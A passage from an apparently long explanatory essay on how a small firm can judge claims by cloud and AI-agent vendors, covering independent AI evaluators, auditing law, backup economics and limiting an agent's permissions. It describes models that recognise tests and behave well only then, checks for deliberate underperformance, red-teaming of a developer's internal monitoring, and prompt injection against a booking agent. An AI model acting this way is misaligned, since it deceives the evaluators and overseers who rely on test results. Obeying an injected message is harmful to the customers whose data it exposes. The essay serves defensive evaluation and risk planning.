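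METR had seen the evidence itself, which met Hardwig's condition. A reader who trusts METR can therefore accept the main conclusion despite the redactions. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own staff disagreed about some of it. When experts who have seen the evidence disagree, other experts would normally want to see it too.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors publish redacted reports for the public but give the full versions to the company's directors and, in some cases, to regulators. They also propose a body, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, that would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Someone other than METR and Anthropic could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

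### Where outside evaluation falls short

Very few organisations can do this work. METR has reviewed Anthropic's reports, tested both companies' systems for monitoring their own agents, investigated the attack on Hugging Face and signed agreements with both. If METR tends to miss a certain kind of problem, it will miss it at both developers, so its two favourable reviews are not independent evidence, just as ten firms that copied one another count as little more than one. In October the companies discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would protect trade secrets but make evaluators even scarcer.

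The methods are also immature. METR and Redwood had so much material from the Hugging Face attack that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often missing key details, wrong, overconfident or very hard to understand. Findings that a person checked against the transcripts therefore deserve more weight. Short exercises can still find faults. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and discovered several new weaknesses, and in October a similar exercise at OpenAI found more. But like Jepsen's tests, these exercises cannot show that no faults remain.

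Evaluators can end their dependence on a developer's money more easily than their dependence on its consent. After the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood said that, apart from the redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed, and they praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. They had no reason to invent this, since it weakens their own work. Rumman Chowdhury, who was a US science envoy for AI under President Biden, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

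More than 200 researchers have signed a public letter that sets out minimum conditions for evaluators, including control of their findings and protection from retaliation. If every evaluator insisted on these conditions, a developer could not avoid them by choosing a more lenient evaluator, though it could still choose to have none.

A model that recognises a test poses a problem even for an evaluator with perfect independence. Suppose that it recognises a share r of the tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes all n tests, the rule of three puts its rate of misbehaviour when it does not suspect a test below

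3/((1 − r)n).

With 10,000 tests and no recognition, the bound is 0.03 per cent. If the model recognises 90 per cent of the tests, only 1,000 of them count, and the bound rises to 0.3 per cent. If it recognises them all, the tests provide no evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test. Nobody knows r, the share of tests recognised, for any current model, because researchers may not notice every time a model recognises a test.

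An evaluator with access inside the company can look at what models did when nobody was testing them. Apollo will examine records of OpenAI staff using the company's models for ordinary work, and METR will sample records of a large training run. At AAL-2, auditors would also look inside the model for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. An outsider who can only send messages to the model has none of this evidence. An evaluator may therefore learn more from a month with internal records than from running many more tests.

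### What the law requires

Both companies agreed to their arrangements voluntarily. In late September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that lists independent evaluation among four safety measures. OpenAI presents its new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The accord is voluntary, though Trump has called it "morally binding", and it has no rules for how the reviews should work. A developer could probably satisfy it with an AAL-1 audit by an evaluator that needed permission to publish.

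Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. Developers would have to have an auditor, but they could still easily avoid an unflattering audit if they could shop around, as SOC 2 vendors do. California's answer is a registry of auditors. A public registry could help the boiler firm's owner check whether an auditor is recognised, though a listing would not show that a particular audit was thorough.

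The European Commission has the strongest powers because it can evaluate a model without the developer's invitation. Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model if the developer's documents do not settle whether the developer complies with the law, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the whole Union. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The boiler firm would benefit directly only if the Commission examined the model behind the firm's agent and published its findings.

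## Deciding how far to rely

The boiler firm has to store its records and answer its customers, even though it will probably never read an independent test of its own agent and nobody outside Amazon can confirm the eleven nines. How much evidence it needs before relying on a vendor depends on how much harm a mistake would do. It could store old advertising leaflets with any vendor that had a decent name, because replacing them would take an afternoon, but it needs stronger evidence before handing over its customer records, because it would probably close if it lost them.

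### Stakes and evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how sure people need to be before accepting a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. Philosophers still disagree about whether the stakes change what a person knows or only what they should do.

In *Evidence, Pragmatics, and Justification*, Fantl and McGrath (2002) imagine a passenger at a Boston station who is going to see friends in Providence. A stranger tells him that the arriving train makes all the small stops, including Foxboro. The stranger heard this from somebody when he bought his own ticket. The passenger hardly cares whether the train stops in Foxboro, and it seems natural to say that he knows it does. Another passenger overhears the remark, but her career depends on getting to Foxboro, so she ought to check before boarding. Fantl and McGrath think she does not know that the train stops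 there, although her evidence is as good as his.

They admit that critics can explain such cases in other ways, so they also give an argument, which can be applied to the boiler firm. Suppose the owner knows that S3 will keep the records, and knows that if it will, a second copy is a waste of money. Then the owner knows that a second copy is a waste of money, and it is rational to skip it. So if skipping it would be irrational, the owner does not know that S3 will keep the records. Philosophers call this view pragmatic encroachment, because it makes knowledge depend partly on practical matters.

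*Pragmatics without Pragmatism*, a reply to Fantl and McGrath, points out that many people find the view extremely implausible. Richard Foley thinks the stakes raise the standard for responsible belief but not for rational belief. Keith Lehrer thinks the worried passenger might know where the train stops, though it could be wrong of her to say so when so much depends on it. In *Defeating pragmatic encroachment?*, McGrath examines another reply, on which people can act on what they know but raising the stakes can't take knowledge away.

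According to pragmatic encroachment, the owner does not know that the records are safe while a second copy is cheap enough to be worth buying. If the backup company then raises its price until the copy is no longer worth buying, the owner may then know that they are safe, although nobody has learned anything about S3. This odd result seems to favour the critics. But the owner does not have to settle the dispute, because both sides can agree that the second passenger should check.

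### A second copy of the records

Suppose the records are worth $2 million to the firm, and a copy with another provider costs $1,500 a year, including staff time. If the firm has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of losing everything in its region, its expected loss is

0.003 × $2,000,000 = $6,000 a year.

The copy is therefore worth buying. The 0.3 per cent is an assumption, slightly above the 0.13 to 0.25 per cent that S3's record in region-years suggests.

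At Amazon's eleven nines of durability, the risk of losing individual files would not by itself justify the copy. A firm with 10,000 files would have about a one in 10 million chance of losing any of them in a year, so even if losing one file cost the full $2 million, the expected loss would be 20 cents a year. If the true risk were 1,000 times higher, the expected loss would still be only $200. But if the estimated risk to the whole region were five times too high, the expected loss from that risk would fall to $1,200, and the copy would no longer pay for itself. The owner should therefore spend any research time on what could destroy a whole region, and almost none on checking Amazon's durability figure.

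The copy breaks even when the yearly chance of losing the data is 0.075 per cent ($1,500/$2,000,000). A firm with its data in Ireland might put the chance of losing the region at 0.05 per cent, which is too low to justify the cost. But a copy with another provider can also protect the firm from a mistaken deletion, a thief with an employee's password or an unpaid bill. If those risks add another 0.1 per cent, the total is 0.15 per cent and the expected yearly loss is $3,000, so the copy is worth its $1,500 cost.

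A firm might also do without the copy if it expects to have time to move. Most of AWS's customers in Bahrain moved in time. If the boiler firm had an 80 per cent chance of doing the same, its expected loss would fall from $6,000 to $1,200.

Customers of the Russian technology company Yandex had much less time. According to 1news.az's *Yandex lost some Cloud customer data after strikes*, Ukrainian drones hit three of its data centres on the nights of 8, 9 and 11 October 2026. Yandex had six, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). In November the company said it could not restore 2.84 per cent of the data in its cloud, which Meduza estimates at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Yandex blamed critical damage to equipment and said the affected customers had no backups on its platform. It said customers who used its backup tools lost nothing.

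Yandex probably didn't invent the loss, but in explaining it, the company partly blamed customers and advertised its backup tools. It has since turned on backups by default for new virtual machines (rented computers in its data centres), which suggests that it believes its explanation. Backups with the same provider were apparently enough this time, when half of its data centres were unaffected.

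Expected loss is also a better guide for an organisation that faces many similar risks than for one that could close after a single loss. A large insurer can treat a 0.3 per cent yearly chance of losing $2 million as a cost of $6,000 a year. The boiler firm has good reason to pay more than that to avoid the risk. Such a loss would happen about once in 330 years, somewhat less often than the one-in-200-year events that Pendleton and colleagues give as an example of what insurers have to weigh. The firm could buy insurance instead of a copy, but a payout would not restore its record of which boilers it had promised to service.

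The firm can still buy more protection than it needs. In May, a cooling failure in one AWS zone in Virginia caused a major outage at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, according to TechChannel's *What AWS Availability Zones Really Mean for Resilience*. Coinbase said its application could not tolerate the delays of communicating between zones, so it had to balance speed against the ability to switch zones. A boiler firm that can write bookings on paper for a day needs a spare copy of its records, but probably doesn't need a spare system that can take over within seconds.

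### When an audit is worth its price

A second copy limits the damage if a vendor's claim is false. An audit can warn the owner before the firm relies on the claim. Suppose that there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent's safeguards are not as good as the developer claims. If they are not, the firm should expect to lose $500,000, which it could avoid if someone warned it in time. An auditor who catches 60 per cent of false claims would save the firm, on average,

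0.1 × 0.6 × $500,000 = $30,000.

The audit is worth at most that much, because auditors also raise false alarms. If q is the chance that the claim is false, c the auditor's catch rate, L the avoidable loss, f the chance that the auditor wrongly rejects a true claim, and K the cost of giving up a sound product, the audit is worth

qcL − (1 − q)fK.

If the auditor wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true claims and each false alarm costs the firm $20,000, the audit's value falls only to $29,100. If the auditor rejects 20 per cent and each false alarm costs $100,000, it falls to $12,000. At 40 per cent and the same $100,000 cost, acting on the auditor's warnings would cost more than it saved, so the audit would be worthless even if it were free.

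Ignoring false alarms, the table shows how the value changes with the other inputs.

| Chance that the claim is false | False claims caught | Avoidable loss | Most the audit is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | $500,000 | $30,000 |
| 1% | 60% | $500,000 | $3,000 |
| 10% | 5% | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| 10% | 60% | $20,000 | $1,200 |

The owner can easily overestimate the avoidable loss. If weak safeguards had only a one in ten chance of leading to a $500,000 leak, the expected loss from a false claim would be $50,000, and the audit would be worth $3,000. The calculation also assumes that the firm would use the agent without an audit. An owner who thought the claim was almost certainly false would not connect the agent, so an audit could help only by changing the owner's mind.

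An audit is worthless to a firm that would ignore the result, such as one that has already decided to keep its vendor whatever the auditor finds. Asking for a SOC 2 report and filing it unread is just as useless, though it costs less.

The boiler firm could not afford even the cheapest AI audit that Brundage and colleagues describe, which costs $300,000 or more. But if a $300,000 audit were worth $30,000 to each of 20 similar firms, they could split the cost at $15,000 each. The European Central Bank (ECB) encourages the banks it supervises to audit cloud providers jointly, and their internal auditors cannot rely solely on certifications or SOC reports, according to Jones Day's *New ECB Guide on Outsourcing Cloud Services to Cloud Service Providers* (2025). Small firms would find a joint audit harder to arrange, partly because each would prefer to let the others pay and then read the result.

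### Needing less trust

The last row of the table suggests that reducing the possible loss is cheaper than an audit. If the owner can cut it from $500,000 to $20,000, it matters much less whether the developer's claim is true.

The most detailed rules on how customers should do this apply to banks. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and investment firms to be able to withstand and recover from technological disruption, as EUR-Lex's *Digital operational resilience for the financial sector* explains. DORA's full text, also on EUR-Lex, imposes stricter duties for services that support a critical or important function, so the law also requires more evidence when more is at stake. For those services, a bank must document and test a plan for leaving the provider. It must also consider whether it could easily replace the provider and whether it depends on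 the same one for several important services. The boiler firm is not subject to DORA, but its owner could ask the same questions in an hour.

The firm can first decide where to keep the second copy. According to PayTechLaw's *ECB Guide on Cloud Outsourcing*, the ECB advises banks to keep backups physically and logically separate from the original system. Physical separation protects against fires and drones. Logical separation means, among other things, that someone who gets into the first account cannot also delete the copy. A copy that automatically repeats every change in the original does not protect against mistakes, because it also repeats a mistaken deletion. The firm should therefore keep older versions, and make new copies often enough that it could tolerate losing the work done since the last one.

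It also has to check that it can use the copy. Suppose an untested copy has a 30 per cent chance of being incomplete or unreadable. It would then prevent only $4,200 of the $6,000 expected loss. If an annual drill, in which staff restore the records to an empty computer, reduced that chance to 5 per cent, it would save a further $1,500 a year for perhaps half a day's work. CMS's *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services* reports that the ECB wants banks to do their own testing too, rather than rely exclusively on a provider's certificates of disaster recovery.

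The firm can protect itself most by narrowing the AI agent's permissions. If the agent can search every customer's record, one successful message from a thief could expose them all. If the booking software gives the agent only the record of the customer it is dealing with, and checks that customer's identity separately, the same message can expose very little. The booking software has to enforce this limit, because a thief's message might cause the agent to ignore an instruction not to look at other records. If the payment system caps total refunds at $1,000 a day, even a thief who controls the agent completely can take no more than that before the staff arrive the next morning. The owner can rely on this cap without trusting the developer's claims about the model.

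Human approval suits actions that nobody can reverse, such as deleting a record or sending an address. It works badly if staff have to approve everything. Suppose the agent proposes 100 actions a day and one in 1,000 is wrong. An employee would see one mistake every ten days, and by then might well be approving proposals without reading them. If only two or three proposals a day needed approval, the employee could consider each one carefully.

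The firm can also increase the agent's powers in stages. The agent might draft replies for staff to send, then book visits, and only later issue refunds. After 300 bookings without a mistake, the firm can be 95 per cent confident, by the rule of three, that the agent's error rate on bookings is below 1 per cent. But a clean record is little protection against thieves, who may not bother to attack an agent until it can issue refunds.

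Contract terms are probably the least useful of these measures to a small firm. DORA requires a bank's contract to state where the provider will store data and to require notice before the provider moves it. The contract must also ensure that the bank can recover its data if the provider becomes insolvent. For important functions, the bank must have rights to inspect and audit the provider, and enough time to move elsewhere when the contract ends. Yet according to DORA's recitals, financial companies often have difficulty negotiating suitable terms or enforcing the rights they have (Springlex, *Article 28 General principles*, 2022). If banks struggle, a firm of forty people can probably only choose between vendors' standard terms. It should look for terms that help before a loss, such as advance notice of changes and an easy way to export its data.

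Many of these measures work much less well when the harm falls on outsiders or is irreversible. The table compares how they work for lost records and for a household's leaked address.

| Measure | If records disappear | If an address leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy with another provider | Replaces them, except for recent changes | No help, and a thief has one more place to look |
| Restore drill | Shows whether the copy works | No help |
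| Narrow permissions | An agent that cannot delete records cannot lose them that way | Fewer addresses are within a thief's reach |
| Human approval | Can stop a mistaken deletion | Helps only if it comes before the agent sends the message |
| Staged use | Reveals common faults while little is at stake | The first households bear the harm while the firm learns |
| Contract terms | May pay for part of the loss | May pay the firm, but not the household |

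For leaks, the firm therefore has to rely mainly on narrow permissions and approval before the agent acts. It should also count the household's losses when deciding which precautions are worthwhile. If a leaked address cost the firm $200 in apologies and the household $20,000 in stolen property, counting only the firm's loss would justify almost no precautions. Under DORA, a bank remains fully responsible for its own legal obligations even when it uses an outside provider. The owner of the boiler firm would do well to adopt the same rule.

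### When to reconsider

The owner should write down the figures behind each decision, because a change in one could reverse it. The second copy is no longer worth paying for if it costs more than $6,000 a year, or if the yearly risk falls below 0.075 per cent. An audit becomes easier to justify if the firm gives the agent access to more records or lets it issue larger refunds.

DORA requires that a bank be able to end a contract with a provider in circumstances that include a significant breach of the law or the contract, a material change in the provider's situation, and evidence that the provider manages technological risk badly. The boiler firm can treat the same circumstances as reasons to reconsider, whether or not it decides to leave.

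New threats to the region should also prompt a review. Iran's Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as potential targets in late March 2026, and Iranian officials had renewed their threats by October, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). Construction of more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, although insurance costs have risen sharply. That should not reassure a small customer much, because developers cannot move a half-finished data centre. The customer may be able to move its records in a few days, so it can act on weaker evidence.

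A partial failure at the vendor may leave little time to act. If the failure of the first zone in Bahrain had raised the chance of losing the whole region within a month to even 1 per cent, a firm with $2 million of records there would have faced an expected loss of $20,000. The firm should then have moved the records if doing so cost less than $20,000.

A vendor may also change its terms before it admits to a problem. According to 1news.az, Yandex added a clause to its user agreement immediately after the second strike, saying it was not liable for outages caused by drone strikes or military action. A customer who noticed the clause might have had two days to copy their data out of Vladimir before the third strike. Customers should also treat a weaker safety policy, or a durability claim that covers fewer disasters, as a possible warning and ask what prompted the change.

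If the agent's developer replaces the underlying model, the firm should return to an earlier stage of use until the new model has built up its own record. After a near miss, the firm should also review how far it relies on the agent. For example, if an employee stops a draft reply that contains another household's address, the firm knows that the agent can reach records it does not need, and it should remove that access before the agent sends another message.
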